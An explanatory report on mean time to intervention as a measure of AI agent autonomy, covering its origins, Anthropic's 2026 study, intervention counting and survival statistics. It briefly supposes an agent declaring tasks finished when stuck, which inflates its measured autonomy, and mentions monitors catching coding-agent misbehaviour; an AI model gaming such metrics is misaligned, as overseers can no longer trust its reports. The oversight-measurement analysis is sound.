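# Mean time to intervention for AI agents: what it measures, how it is used to rank autonomy, and how it misleads

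## What the metric measures and where it comes from

Mean time to intervention is the average time that an AI agent works before a person steps in. Companies and researchers use it, under several names, to describe how autonomous an agent is in practice and to compare agents, usually assuming that a longer time is better. It equals the total time the agent operated divided by the number of interventions in that time. If an agent operated for 40 hours and people intervened 8 times, its mean time to intervention is 5 hours.

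Here, an agent is an AI system that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. A coding agent, for example, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits the file again. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) surveys how researchers evaluate agents and finds no standard definition. It compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with Anthropic's, in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. A chatbot that makes one web search and a program that works on a codebase all night may both be called agents, but comparing their mean times to intervention is not very informative.

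An agent's run, which some sources call a turn, starts with a human input and lasts until the agent finishes, stops to ask for input, fails, or is interrupted. A session is a series of runs between the same person and agent on related work. Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a login bug, and it reports a fix after six minutes. She then asks for a test to cover the fix, and stops the agent after two minutes because it is editing the wrong file. That session has two runs, eight minutes of operating time, and one intervention, if only the stop counts.

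An intervention is an act by which a person changes, permits, corrects or ends the agent's work. The developer's stop was an interruption, meaning that she initiated it while the agent was working. If the agent had paused to ask which file she meant, that would have been an agent-initiated stop. Sources differ on whether they count her answer, or a click on an "approve" button, as an intervention, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

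People supervise agents in two main ways. They can approve each action before the agent takes it, or they can let the agent act while they watch, and step in when something looks wrong. Lassiter and Bent reproduce the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's terms, "human-in-the-loop" for approval and "human-on-the-loop" for watching. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to decide manually on each action. Users can switch to automatic approval, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that they do so more often as they gain experience.

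The same agent produces very different intervals under the two arrangements. If every approval counts as an intervention, the interval cannot be longer than the time between two actions. If a person watches the agent instead, the interval depends on what they notice and how patient they are. Mean time to intervention therefore measures exercised autonomy, meaning how independently an agent operates in a given deployment, rather than what it could do or what its permissions allow. Anthropic's researchers likewise describe autonomy in general as something the model, the user and the product create together.

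### Two quantities under one phrase

"Mean time to intervention" can mean the average time an agent works before a person steps in, or the average time a person takes to step in once something has gone wrong. People usually read a longer working time as better, whereas a shorter response time is better. The sections after this one are about working time.

*Common Metrics for Human-Robot Interaction* (Steinfeld, Fong and colleagues, 2006) separates how often operators intervene from how long they take to respond. It lists the number of operator interventions per unit of time as one measure of robot navigation. Under robot management, it lists "intervention response time", the delay between a robot meeting a problem and its operator acting. This delay includes the time to deliver the robot's request, for the operator to notice it, to understand the situation and plan, and to act. Timing starts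 either when the robot first asks for help or when the operator first recognises the problem. Starting at recognition leaves out the time when the robot was in trouble and nobody knew, which may be the longest part of the delay.

The vocabulary of computer operations makes confusion more likely. Atlassian's *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*, a guide for teams that handle outages, covers both mean time between failures, which should be high, and mean time to acknowledge, the delay between an alert and the start of work on it, which should be low. The guide also warns that the R in MTTR may stand for repair, recovery, respond or resolve. In that field, "mean time to" followed by a human action normally refers to a delay that teams try to reduce, so a reader who works in it could easily assume, wrongly, that mean time to intervention should be low.

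One system can do well on working time and badly on response time. An agent that reconciles a firm's invoices overnight might need 5 interventions in 200 hours of operation, which gives a mean time to intervention of 40 hours. If each time the agent began posting payments to the wrong account at ten in the evening and the staff found out at eight the next morning, the response time is ten hours. The delay also inflates the working time, because the hours the agent spent making errors are counted in it. Had the staff caught each error at once, the same five interventions would have fallen within 150 hours of operation, and the mean would have been 30 hours.

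### From machines to software agents

The ratio comes from reliability engineering, where it is called the mean time between failures. Electropedia's *mean operating time between failures* (2015), an entry in the official vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as the "expectation of the duration of the operating time between failures". This expectation is a property of the equipment, and dividing hours by failures only estimates it from one stretch of records. Under the entry, the term applies only to repairable items, and a separate term, mean operating time to failure, covers those that can't be repaired. An agent is closer to a repairable item, since it carries on after a person corrects it, so "between interventions" is strictly a better description of the usual calculation than "to intervention", though both forms are in use.

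A machine can also need a person without having broken down. The makers of chip-manufacturing equipment had to deal with this early. Their industry association, SEMI, first published its E10 standard for equipment reliability in 1986, according to Pomorski, in *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification for Definition and Measurement*. As Weidman (2009), in *Practical Reliability Engineering for Semiconductor Equipment*, summarised the standard, an "assist" is an unplanned interruption after which something outside the machine restarts it, with no new parts beyond specified consumables and no further departure from its specifications. Any other unplanned interruption is a failure. Each kind has its own mean, and the rates add up:

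1 / (mean time between interrupts) = 1 / (mean time between assists) + 1 / (mean time between failures)

If a machine runs for 1,000 hours with 4 failures and 16 assists, its mean time between failures is 250 hours, its mean time between assists is 62.5 hours, and its mean time between interrupts of either kind is 50 hours. Someone could therefore quote 250 or 50 hours from the same log, depending on which events they count. Assists are the older standard's closest equivalent to interventions in an agent's work, but the match is imperfect because either a human operator or a host computer may restart the machine.

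Robotics changed the purpose of the measure. An engineer counts failures in order to judge a machine, whereas Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, wanted to know how much human attention a robot consumes. They measured a robot's autonomy by its "neglect time", the time a user can ignore the robot before its effectiveness falls below an acceptable threshold. From this they derived "fan-out", an estimate of how many robots one person can run at once:

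fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) / interaction effort

In the simplest version, interaction effort is the time spent instructing the robot. If a robot does 55 minutes of useful work after five minutes of instruction, one person could in theory run (5 + 55) / 5 = 12 robots. In practice the number is lower, because keeping track of twelve robots makes each interaction harder. Being able to run more robots is the best reason for wanting a long interval, but it holds only while each robot stays above the threshold.

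Olsen and Goodrich described two ways to measure neglect time. They could give a robot a random goal and time how long it ran without a user before its effectiveness dropped, or they could observe real use and stop the clock at the drop or the user's next instruction, whichever came first. The second method is the closer precursor of mean time to intervention, and they recognized a weakness in it, since a user who distrusts the robot steps in sooner. They also pointed out that a designer can lengthen neglect time just by slowing the robot down.

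Later robot projects used the measure outside the laboratory. *The STRANDS Project* (2016) put mobile robots into care and security settings and tracked "total system lifetime", which reset to zero after an unrecoverable failure or an expert intervention that the robot had not requested. A robot can reach a long lifetime by doing nothing, so the researchers also reported an autonomy percentage. For self-driving cars, *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) defined mean time between interventions as total uptime divided by the number of interventions, and reported 106 seconds of autonomous driving per intervention for a mail-delivery vehicle on a university campus. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025) took the measure from the driving literature and applied it to walking robots. Both the system and the conditions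 changed during its tests, and the researchers declined to claim any particular level of autonomy from the result.

By March 2025, the metric had spread to software agents. In *Time between disengagements*, Weichel (2025) borrowed the term from self-driving and applied it to the time coding agents work before needing human input. He wrote for Gitpod, a seller of development environments that is now called Ona, and said the firm measured its own product by how far it extended this interval, from seconds to minutes to hours. He claimed that a longer interval "translates directly into sweeping productivity gains", but offered no measurements to support this. Whether a longer interval indicates better quality needs testing.

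Research on agents in 2026 has mostly counted interventions without measuring time. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for people and agents working together, defines a human intervention rate as the share of steps that humans contribute, and treats it as a description of cost, not a score. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on agents for molecular science, divides the number of mandatory human checkpoints by the number of consequential decisions. The survey by Lassiter and Bent also gives a human intervention rate, in per-run and per-step versions. None of these can be converted into a mean time without further data. For example, an agent that takes a hundred steps in a minute and one that takes a hundred steps in a day can have the same rate per step.

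No standards body appears to have defined mean time to intervention for AI agents, so each source has to supply its own definition. Equipment makers who disagree about a figure can refer to the International Electrotechnical Commission's definitions or to E10, but sellers and buyers of agents have no such text.

### Anthropic's study of February 2026

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, which Anthropic published on 18 February 2026, provides the largest body of evidence on how long agents work in ordinary use. Its findings are relevant to most of the questions that follow.

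The researchers used two kinds of data. Interactive Claude Code sessions covered whole workflows, so the researchers could see how long the agent ran, when users interrupted it and when it stopped to ask. Data from the public API, through which other companies build on Anthropic's models, covered thousands of customers. The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API, each a single action such as running a command or sending a message. They could not reliably join those calls into sessions, so the API sample can show what kinds of action agents take and whether a person seems to be involved, but not how long an agent worked before anyone stepped in.

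For Claude Code, Anthropic measured "turn duration", the time from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. This is the length of a run, which differs from mean time to intervention. Suppose an agent does ten runs of six minutes each, and the user interrupts one of them at the six-minute mark. The average run lasts 6 minutes, but operating time divided by interventions is 60 minutes, because the other nine runs ended without an intervention (a later section covers such "censored" runs). Anthropic calls turn duration an imperfect proxy for autonomy and notes that a more capable model may finish the same work sooner and so have shorter turns.

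Claude produced most of the labels in the study. It judged how complex each task was, whether a human was involved, and why users interrupted, and it rated how risky and how autonomous each API action looked on a scale from 1 to 10. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so they checked the labels against internal data where they could. They found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so the study's figures for human involvement are upper bounds. The turn durations are more reliable because they are measured from elapsed time and don't depend on a model's judgement.

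The study as a whole has other limits. All the data come from one provider, Anthropic, which also sells the product it studied. Claude Code users overwhelmingly do software engineering, where a person can check the work by running the code, and people may supervise agents differently where checking is harder. Sampling by tool call gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls. Anthropic could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work afterwards, or tell real deployments from security tests.

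The data also cover a short period, from late 2025 to early 2026, when the market was changing fast. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February. A later Anthropic report builds on the study with data through April 2026, from about 400,000 interactive sessions by some 235,000 people, but it still covers only Claude Code.

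## What counts as an intervention

People intervene in an agent's work for many reasons, and only some of them are faults in the agent. The mean time to intervention can vary several-fold depending on which acts are counted. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes a group of agents that translated six programs, and reports 29 interventions by the user. The agents asked for help 125 times, but another agent standing in for the user handled 96 of those requests. The paper also excludes four brief recoveries, such as restarting an agent that had hung. The number of interventions could therefore be 29, 33 or 125, and the mean time to intervention would be more than four times as long at 29 as at 125.

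The *Agent Autonomy Score*, a guide for software teams from the consultancy VirtusLab, defines an intervention as answering the agent's question, editing its code, starting an automated test run by hand, fixing a failed test so that the agent can continue, or revising the task midway. VirtusLab uses this list to calculate the share of tasks an agent completes without intervention, but the same list would work for calculating a mean time to intervention. The guide excludes planned checkpoints because counting them would pressure teams to remove people from decisions where their judgement helps.

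### Approvals, answers and credentials

A routine approval lets the agent take an action it has already proposed. Approvals mostly reflect how the team set the agent's permissions, since a flawless agent under the same settings would need just as many. A refusal is more informative because it means the person judged the proposed action wrong. Refusals should therefore be counted with corrections, even though they come from the same dialog box as approvals.

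Counting approvals as interventions can reverse a trend in measured autonomy. Anthropic observed that people with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Counting approvals could therefore make agents look more independent as users gain experience, while counting only interruptions could make the same agents look less independent.

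An answer to an agent's question shows that the agent lacked something, either a fact or permission. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, a set of 156 short scenarios for testing when agents should ask, keeps these apart. An agent that asks which of two files with the same name the user means needs a fact, whereas an agent that asks whether it may permanently delete a file needs permission. Pochampally also tested what happened when the only reply was a plain "yes". That settled simple permission questions 97.5% of the time, but it worked far less reliably for questions that mixed the two. A log that records only "user replied" hides this difference. (Whether a question is itself a fault is a matter for a later section.)

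A person who supplies a missing password or access token is filling a gap in the setup. A team can often prevent this kind of intervention by granting access before the run starts, which lengthens the mean time to intervention even though the agent has not improved. Sometimes the gap is deliberate, as when a firm withholds the password to its payment system so that a person has to be present.

### Corrections, changes of mind and takeovers

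A correction in mid-run is the best everyday evidence that an agent has made a mistake. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who agreed to share their logs. In one example, a user asked an agent to update a README file, and the agent began running installation commands. The user interrupted it and repeated the request word for word.

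Other corrections are harder to classify. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, had 20 people complete web tasks with an agent and asked them why they stepped in. Some stepped in because the agent had ignored a stated requirement, such as a price limit on shoes. Others had asked it to buy toothpaste without naming a brand, and realised they had a preference only when they saw what it was choosing. The first group corrected an error and the second added a detail missing from their own instructions, but in a log both look like a pause followed by a new message.

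A change of requirements differs from a correction because the agent's work may have been right until the user wanted something else. An analyst has to compare the new instruction with the original one to tell the two apart. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a study of how software engineering students oversee AI, codes each intervention by what in the output prompted it, why the student acted, what the student did and how. Recording the reason separately from the act can help an analyst avoid counting a change of mind as an error.

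In a takeover, the person does part of the work. Huq and colleagues count an unbroken stretch of human control as one intervention, so ten clicks in a row count once. Their participants took over when the agent was stuck in a loop or could not operate a drop-down menu. They also took over to prevent mistakes, especially ones they could not undo, and in those cases nobody knows whether the agent would have erred. Some people handed control back after a few steps, while others finished the task themselves. Counting interventions does not distinguish short ones from long ones, so VirtusLab advises teams to log how long each one takes. Answering a simple question might take 30 seconds, and debugging a failed task 30 minutes.

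### Stops, repairs and monitors

An emergency stop ends a run to prevent or limit harm. It is the most serious intervention if the danger was real, but a nervous supervisor can also stop an agent that was doing nothing wrong. Most interruptions are less dramatic. In the data that Baumann and colleagues collected, presenting a finished plan made up 14.7% of the agent's last actions in interrupted turns, but only 0.1% of all actions. Users who interrupted at that point stopped the agent before it changed any code, which is closer to refusing an approval than to making an emergency stop.

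Repair after the run is easy to leave out because the agent has already stopped, but omitting it greatly lowers the count of interventions. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, but after 45.7% of turns they pushed back in their next message by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting that something was still broken. Users did one or the other in 50.2% of turns, so counting interruptions alone gives about one intervention every 22 turns, and adding pushback gives one every two turns. Not all pushback is evidence of a fault, because a language model labelled it and a "correction" could include information that the user had not given before. Users can also repair work without sending a message. Before saving the final version, they deleted about 30% of the lines of code that agents wrote, which a count of messages would miss.

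A stop by an automated monitor is not an intervention under the definition used here, because no person acts, but it can replace one and should be counted separately. *Wink* (2026) describes a system that detects a coding agent's misbehaviour during a run and gives it guidance to get back on course. *Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) trains a monitor that allows a coding agent's next action, redirects the agent, or pauses it when it needs information or authority it lacks. Only the pause requires a person. If a firm installs such a monitor, people will step in less often even if the agent makes as many errors as before. This saves human attention, which may be what the firm wanted, but the longer time between interventions is not evidence of a better agent.

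### Anthropic's reasons for stops and interruptions

Anthropic's study also breaks down why work stops in Claude Code, using a sample of 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns. The last column below gives this report's own classification of the reasons by fault, based on their wording, which is not part of Anthropic's study.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | Evidence of a fault in the agent? |
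|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Not by itself |
| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Not by itself; it may lack a tool |
| Claude | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | No, if the request was unclear |
| Claude | To request missing credentials or access | 12% | No, a gap in the setup |
| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11% | No |
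| User | To add missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Sometimes |
| User | Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | Usually |
| User | Had enough help to proceed alone | 7% | No |
| User | Wanted to take the next step personally | 7% | No |
| User | Changed the requirements | 5% | No |

The stops that agents initiated give little direct evidence of faults. The user may want a choice of approaches when the decision is about cost or taste. An agent may ask for test results because only the user can see the screen on which the program runs.

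The clearest evidence of a fault is the 17% of interruptions in which Claude was slow, hanging or excessive, though a slow network or computer could explain some of those. The largest group, at 32%, combines corrections, which suggest that the agent made a mistake, with missing context, which the user may have forgotten to mention. At least 19% of interruptions (the last three rows) show no sign of a fault, including the 7% in which the agent had already helped enough.

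The five listed reasons for interrupting add up to 68% because Anthropic's list is not exhaustive. If the 17% all reflect faults, then faults could have caused anywhere from 17% to 81% of interruptions, depending on how many of those in the mixed group and those with unlisted reasons were also caused by faults. That range is too wide to convert a count of interruptions into a count of errors. The reasons are also uncertain because Claude inferred them and users did not state them.

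### One log counted four ways

Suppose an agent runs for ten hours while a person approves 20 actions, answers 5 questions, corrects it 4 times and triggers 1 emergency stop. The mean time to intervention depends on which of these 30 acts count.

| Acts counted | Number | Mean time to intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 30 | 20 minutes |
| Everything except approvals | 10 | 1 hour |
| Corrections and the emergency stop | 5 | 2 hours |
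| The emergency stop only | 1 | 10 hours |

All four results are correct, and the longest is 30 times the shortest. A seller could advertise that an agent "works ten hours between interventions" even though its user clicks or types something every 20 minutes.

Which interventions to count depends on the reader's question. A manager who wants to know how often the agent will interrupt staff should count all of them, including approvals. Someone who wants to know how often the agent goes wrong should count corrections, stops, and repairs made after the run. If the user in this example also had to fix five pieces of finished work, the mean time to intervention would fall from 2 hours to 1.

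The 20-minute figure depends heavily on a setting. If the user switched on automatic approval and nothing else changed, it would rise to 1 hour. The 10-hour figure is based on a single stop. One more stop would halve it, and with no stops there would be no mean to report.

A simple remedy is to publish the rate for each class, which here is 2 approvals, 0.5 answers, 0.4 corrections and 0.1 emergency stops per hour. Readers can then add the rates for the classes they care about, as they can with assists and failures in chip-making equipment, and calculate the mean time between those interventions. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues, 2026) also avoids relying on a single count, assessing the autonomy of supply-chain agents along separate dimensions of delegation, consultation and collaboration.

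### Whether people agree on when to intervene

Even with a fixed list of acts that count as interventions, the count depends on when the supervisor thinks one is due. Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, tested whether people agree about this. Three trained annotators, working independently from the same written instructions, read the record of one coding agent's 56-action run and marked where the agent should pause, reflect or clarify something. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Six actions were flagged by more than one annotator, and none by all three.

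Modgil summarised this with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the annotators' disagreement with the disagreement to expect if the same labels fell at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict, and negative when they agree less than that. Three annotators form three pairs, so 56 actions give 168 comparisons. Nobody flagged 33 of the actions. On each of the other 23, one or two annotators raised a flag, so two of the three pairs disagreed, for a total of 46 disagreements and a disagreement rate of 0.274. Scattering the 29 flags at random would give an expected rate of 0.287. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2738/0.2874, or 0.047, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff suggests as a tentative minimum for reliable data.

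All three annotators gave the same answer on 33 of 56 actions, so the result would look much better without the correction for chance. But on all 33 they chose to leave the agent alone, and people who rarely flag anything will agree on that most of the time by chance.

The differing totals matter as much for mean time to intervention as the low alpha does. If each flag were a real intervention, the same run would average one intervention every 7 actions under the first annotator, every 9.3 under the second and every 3.7 under the third.

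This is weak evidence for a general rule. The trace came from a single run in which the agent struggled for a long time before fixing the bug, so there were many plausible moments to step in. Annotators might have agreed more on a smoother run. The instructions also affected what annotators flagged. One annotator first flagged 53 of the 56 actions, and Modgil discarded that attempt and asked for another after stressing that interventions should be rare. The annotators were also reading a record of a finished run, whereas a real intervention early in the run would have changed everything after it.

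Modgil has since published a second version of the paper with an erratum about the software that modelled the agent's "frustration" and triggered an intervention when the level got too high. The first version attributed the absence of recovery to the agents, but the software had no way to register recovery, and the step that should have let frustration fade never ran. The erratum does not affect the agreement result, because the annotators' labels did not depend on that software.

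Larger studies with narrower questions find more agreement. For *DelegationBench*, three computer-science students labelled all 156 scenarios. Alpha was 0.543 on whether the agent should act or hold back, and 0.437 when they also had to choose between asking permission, asking for a fact and refusing. Both figures are much higher than 0.047, but still below Krippendorff's minimum. The students had an easier job than Modgil's annotators, because they judged one proposed action at a time and did not have to find the critical moments in a long run. They still split almost evenly on actions that the user had not asked for, with 52.8% of their votes in favour of going ahead.

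Agreement on when to intervene can be very high when the fault is exactly defined. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) studied agents that ask an unnecessary question, such as which draft to send when only one fits the request. A fixed rule decided when to intervene, and people who judged the episodes blind agreed with the rule, with a kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.90 to 0.97. Each episode had only three items to choose from and a known right answer, which real work seldom offers.

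Part of the disagreement may come from requiring people to pick the same action. *PASTABench* (2026), a safety test for agents, accepts any stop between the first clear warning sign and the last step before irreversible harm. Under that rule, two supervisors who stop an agent three actions apart can both be right. However, a language model sets that window, so the test does not show that people would agree on where it begins.

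*Learning When and How to Intervene* instead bases its labels on whether stepping in would make the agent more likely to complete the task than leaving it alone. If the agent has already noticed its mistake and begun a reasonable recovery, the label is no. This comes close to identifying a needed intervention, one without which the result would have been unacceptable. But the language model that assigned the labels could see what the agent did next, which isn't possible for a person watching a live run.

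Supervisors differ in habit as well as judgement. Huq and colleagues gave their 20 participants the same ten standard tasks, along with ten of their own choosing, and found four styles of supervision. Some people rarely stepped in, while others often did and traded control back and forth with the agent. A team that replaces one kind of supervisor with another can expect a different mean time to intervention from the same agent on the same work.

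## Which clock and which average

Once a team has settled which acts count as interventions, it has to decide what to divide by the number of interventions. Operating time is the usual choice, but a log contains several kinds of time, and a team can also measure the work in steps, tool calls or tasks. A step is one call to the model plus any tool calls that result from it.

Suppose a developer keeps an agent's session open for eight hours and intervenes four times. The agent runs for two of those hours, including 80 minutes waiting for tests to finish. It takes 600 steps, makes 720 tool calls and works on 12 tasks.

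| Denominator | Total | Per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Time the session was open | 8 hours | 2 hours |
| Time the agent was running | 2 hours | 30 minutes |
| Running time without the waits | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Steps | 600 | 150 |
| Tool calls | 720 | 180 |
| Tasks | 12 | 3 |

The first row mostly measures how long the developer was away. *TraceLab*, by Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, analysed about 4,300 sessions that 43 developers ran with Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, between September 2025 and June 2026. The average session stayed open for 8.2 hours. Gaps before the developer's next message took up 92.3% of that time, and the model and its tools worked for about 40 minutes. Dividing session time by the number of interventions would therefore give an interval about twelve times as long as dividing working time would.

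Analysts who want to keep some of the idle time use different rules to decide how much to count. Zhu and colleagues also tried capping each gap at one hour, which cut the average session from 8.2 hours to 1.8. Baumann and colleagues left every idle period longer than two minutes out of their measure of session time.

Waiting inside a run is harder to deal with. Jellyfish Research, an engineering-analytics company, studied Claude Code telemetry in *AI Agent Autonomy*. The study separates "wall minutes", the time from the start of a turn to its end, from "active minutes", in which the program showed at least one sign of activity. In a small sample of the longest runs, the researchers found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another checked on something every ten minutes without producing any output.

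An agent has few chances to make a mistake while it waits for tests, so waiting lengthens the time to intervention without showing anything about the agent's judgement. Waits should count when measuring how long staff can leave an agent alone, because staff are free during them, but not when measuring how often the agent goes wrong.

In the data from Zhu and colleagues, about half of the agents' working time passed during tool calls longer than a minute, which were only 4% of all calls. Tools accounted for about 60% of the time agents spent on requests, and these slow calls took up 85% of the tool time. Some were commands, but others were subagents at work or questions waiting for the user's answer.

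Counting steps or tool calls avoids the problem of waiting, but the result depends on how the agent uses its tools. In the same data, 21.7% of Codex's tool calls used a tool that sends input to a running command or waits for it to finish. An agent that checks a slow build every ten seconds will make many more tool calls between interventions than one that waits for the build to end, though both do the same work. An agent that packs ten commands into one call will make fewer calls than one that runs them separately.

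Counting tasks per intervention has the opposite weakness, because it treats all tasks as equal even though they vary enormously in size. In the trace, the median request needed 2 tool calls, the mean was 10.8, and one request in a hundred needed at least 113.

### Why a faster model gets a shorter interval

Mean time to intervention is the product of two quantities:

mean time to intervention = steps per intervention × time per step

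If people intervene once every 100 steps and each step takes 6 seconds, the mean time to intervention is 10 minutes. If the agent then works twice as fast and people still intervene every 100 steps, the mean falls to 5 minutes. The agent makes no more mistakes than before and completes the same amount of work between interventions, yet by this measure its autonomy has halved. Conversely, designers can raise the mean by slowing the agent down, as Olsen and Goodrich noticed with robots.

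The shorter interval is meaningful because a supervisor of the faster agent has to step in twice as often. But the agent also does twice as much work per hour, so a given project still needs the same number of interventions.

A faster model usually speeds up only part of each step, because the tools take as long as before. In the trace, generating the model's output took 41% of the time spent on requests, so doubling its speed would shorten the interval by about a fifth. Anthropic offers a "Fast Mode" for its Opus 4.6 model that generates output 2.5 times as fast. By the same calculation, a company that switched it on might see its mean time to intervention drop by about a quarter, for example from 60 minutes to 45.

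Measuring work by how long a person would need for it takes speed out of the comparison. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, does this with its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimated nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic reported this alongside its own figure for Claude Code, where about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, and warned that the two can't be compared directly. METR's figure describes the difficulty of a task, and an agent may finish a five-hour task in much less than five hours.

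### Several agents at once

Suppose an agent divides a job among four subagents, which work side by side for 30 minutes, and the user intervenes once. The interval is 30 minutes in wall-clock time, but two hours if we add up the subagents' working times. Baumann and colleagues found that the agent handed at least one task to a subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions, though not always to several at once.

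Reliability engineers routinely add up the hours of separate machines. As Reliability Analytics Corporation's *MTBF Test Time Calculation* explains, when the failure rate is constant, testing one unit for 100 hours is equivalent to testing ten units for 10 hours each. This reasoning applies less well to subagents, because they usually work from the same instructions. If the main agent misreads the request, all four subagents may go wrong together, and a single message from the user then corrects four errors but counts as one intervention.

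Adding up agent hours also hides the supervisor's workload. If someone supervises ten independent agents that each need an intervention once an hour on average, the mean time to intervention is 60 minutes per agent, but the supervisor has to step in about every 6 minutes. Anyone deciding how many agents to assign to each person needs the second figure.

### Three averages from ten runs

Even with a single clock, the average can be calculated in more than one way. For example, a log might record ten runs, timed in minutes of operation. Four ended when a person intervened, at 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes. The other six finished without an intervention after 5, 5, 15, 40, 90 and 120 minutes. The agent operated for 395 minutes in total.

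| Average | Calculation | Result | Result if the 60-minute run had finished unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the runs with an intervention | 120 / 4 | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Mean of all runs | 395 / 10 | 39.5 minutes | 39.5 minutes |
| Total time over interventions | 395 / 4 | 98.75 minutes | 131.7 minutes |

The last column shows each average after the agent improves slightly and no longer needs intervention in the 60-minute run. The mean of the intervened runs gets worse, falling from 30 minutes to 20, because the longest interval is no longer counted. The mean of all runs doesn't change, and only the third average rises.

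The first average fails because it excludes the 90-minute and 120-minute runs, which are the best evidence in the log that the agent can work for a long time on its own. The second average includes them but treats the end of the task as an intervention, so it measures how long the runs were, which depends on how people divide up their requests. If the user had split each of the six uninterrupted runs into two shorter requests, the mean of all runs would have fallen from 39.5 minutes to 24.7, with the same work and the same four interventions.

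Statisticians call the six finished runs censored. For the run that finished at 40 minutes, we know only that the time to intervention was more than 40 minutes, because the job ended before anyone intervened. A run is also censored if the program crashes or is still running when someone extracts the log.

The third average uses this partial information correctly, provided that interventions arrive at a constant rate. Call the rate λ per minute. The chance that a run lasts t minutes without an intervention is then e^(−λt). A run with an intervention at t minutes contributes λe^(−λt) to the likelihood of the whole log, and a censored run contributes only e^(−λt). Multiplying the ten terms gives

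likelihood = λ⁴ × e^(−395λ)

This is largest when λ = 4/395, or one intervention per 98.75 minutes. That mean time is all 395 minutes divided by the four interventions.

The calculation also assumes that the end of a run is unrelated to the risk of an intervention. That assumption fails if an agent tends to declare a task finished when it is stuck. Suppose the two 5-minute runs ended that way, and that the user would have stepped in a minute later if the agent had kept going. The log would then have contained six interventions in 397 minutes, for a mean of 66 minutes. Giving up early therefore raised the agent's measured mean by about half.

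If the team counts a correction made just after a run, that run is no longer censored. One such correction after the 90-minute run would lower the mean to 395/5, or 79 minutes.

Even if neither assumption holds, the agent in this log did operate for 98.75 minutes per intervention. The assumptions are needed to treat this figure as an estimate of how long the agent would typically run before an intervention if the work didn't run out.

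### How much four interventions can establish

Four interventions are very few, so the estimate is imprecise. With a constant rate, the chi-square distribution gives an approximate 95% interval for the true mean, where T is the total time and r is the number of interventions:

lower limit = 2T / χ²(0.975, with 2r + 2 degrees of freedom)

upper limit = 2T / χ²(0.025, with 2r degrees of freedom)

For this log, 2T is 790 minutes. The chi-square value for the lower limit, with 10 degrees of freedom, is 20.48, which gives a limit of 790/20.48, or 39 minutes. The value for the upper limit, with 8 degrees of freedom, is 2.18, which gives 790/2.18, or 362 minutes. The log is therefore compatible with a true mean from 39 minutes to about 6 hours.

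If the true mean were at the lower limit of 39 minutes, 395 minutes would contain about ten interventions on average, with only a 2.5% chance of four or fewer. If it were at the upper limit of 362 minutes, the same period would contain about one on average, with only a 2.5% chance of four or more.

The interval is approximate because the formula was designed for tests with a stopping rule set in advance. Reliability Analytics Corporation distinguishes tests that stop after a set number of failures from tests that stop after a set number of hours, and a log of ordinary work is neither. Quanterion's *Confidence Bounds on the Mean Time Between Failure (MTBF)* cites a comparison of seven methods for tests of fixed length, including one that uses 2r degrees of freedom for both limits. That method would raise the lower limit here from 39 minutes to 45, a small change compared with the width of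 the interval.

With 100 interventions, the same formula gives much narrower limits, about 18% below the estimate and 23% above it. In practice the uncertainty is likely to be greater, because interventions tend to cluster. A user who has just corrected an agent is probably watching it closely and may soon correct it again.

### The survival curve

A team that doesn't want to assume a constant rate can use the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It estimates the share of runs that would reach each point without an intervention. The estimate changes only when an intervention occurs, and the method then multiplies it by the share of runs still going just before it that continued without one.

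| Minute | Runs still going | Share without an intervention | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 20 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 30 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.583 |
| 60 | 3 | 2/3 | 0.389 |

By minute 10, the two 5-minute runs had finished. One of the remaining eight had an intervention, so the estimate fell to 7/8. The 15-minute run then finished, so six runs were still going at minute 20. Finished runs count for as long as they lasted and then drop out without lowering the curve.

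The median time to intervention is 60 minutes, the first point at which the curve reaches 0.5 or less. A constant rate with a mean of 98.75 minutes would give a median of 98.75 × ln 2, or about 68 minutes. The two medians are fairly close, but the drop at minute 60 is based on only three runs.

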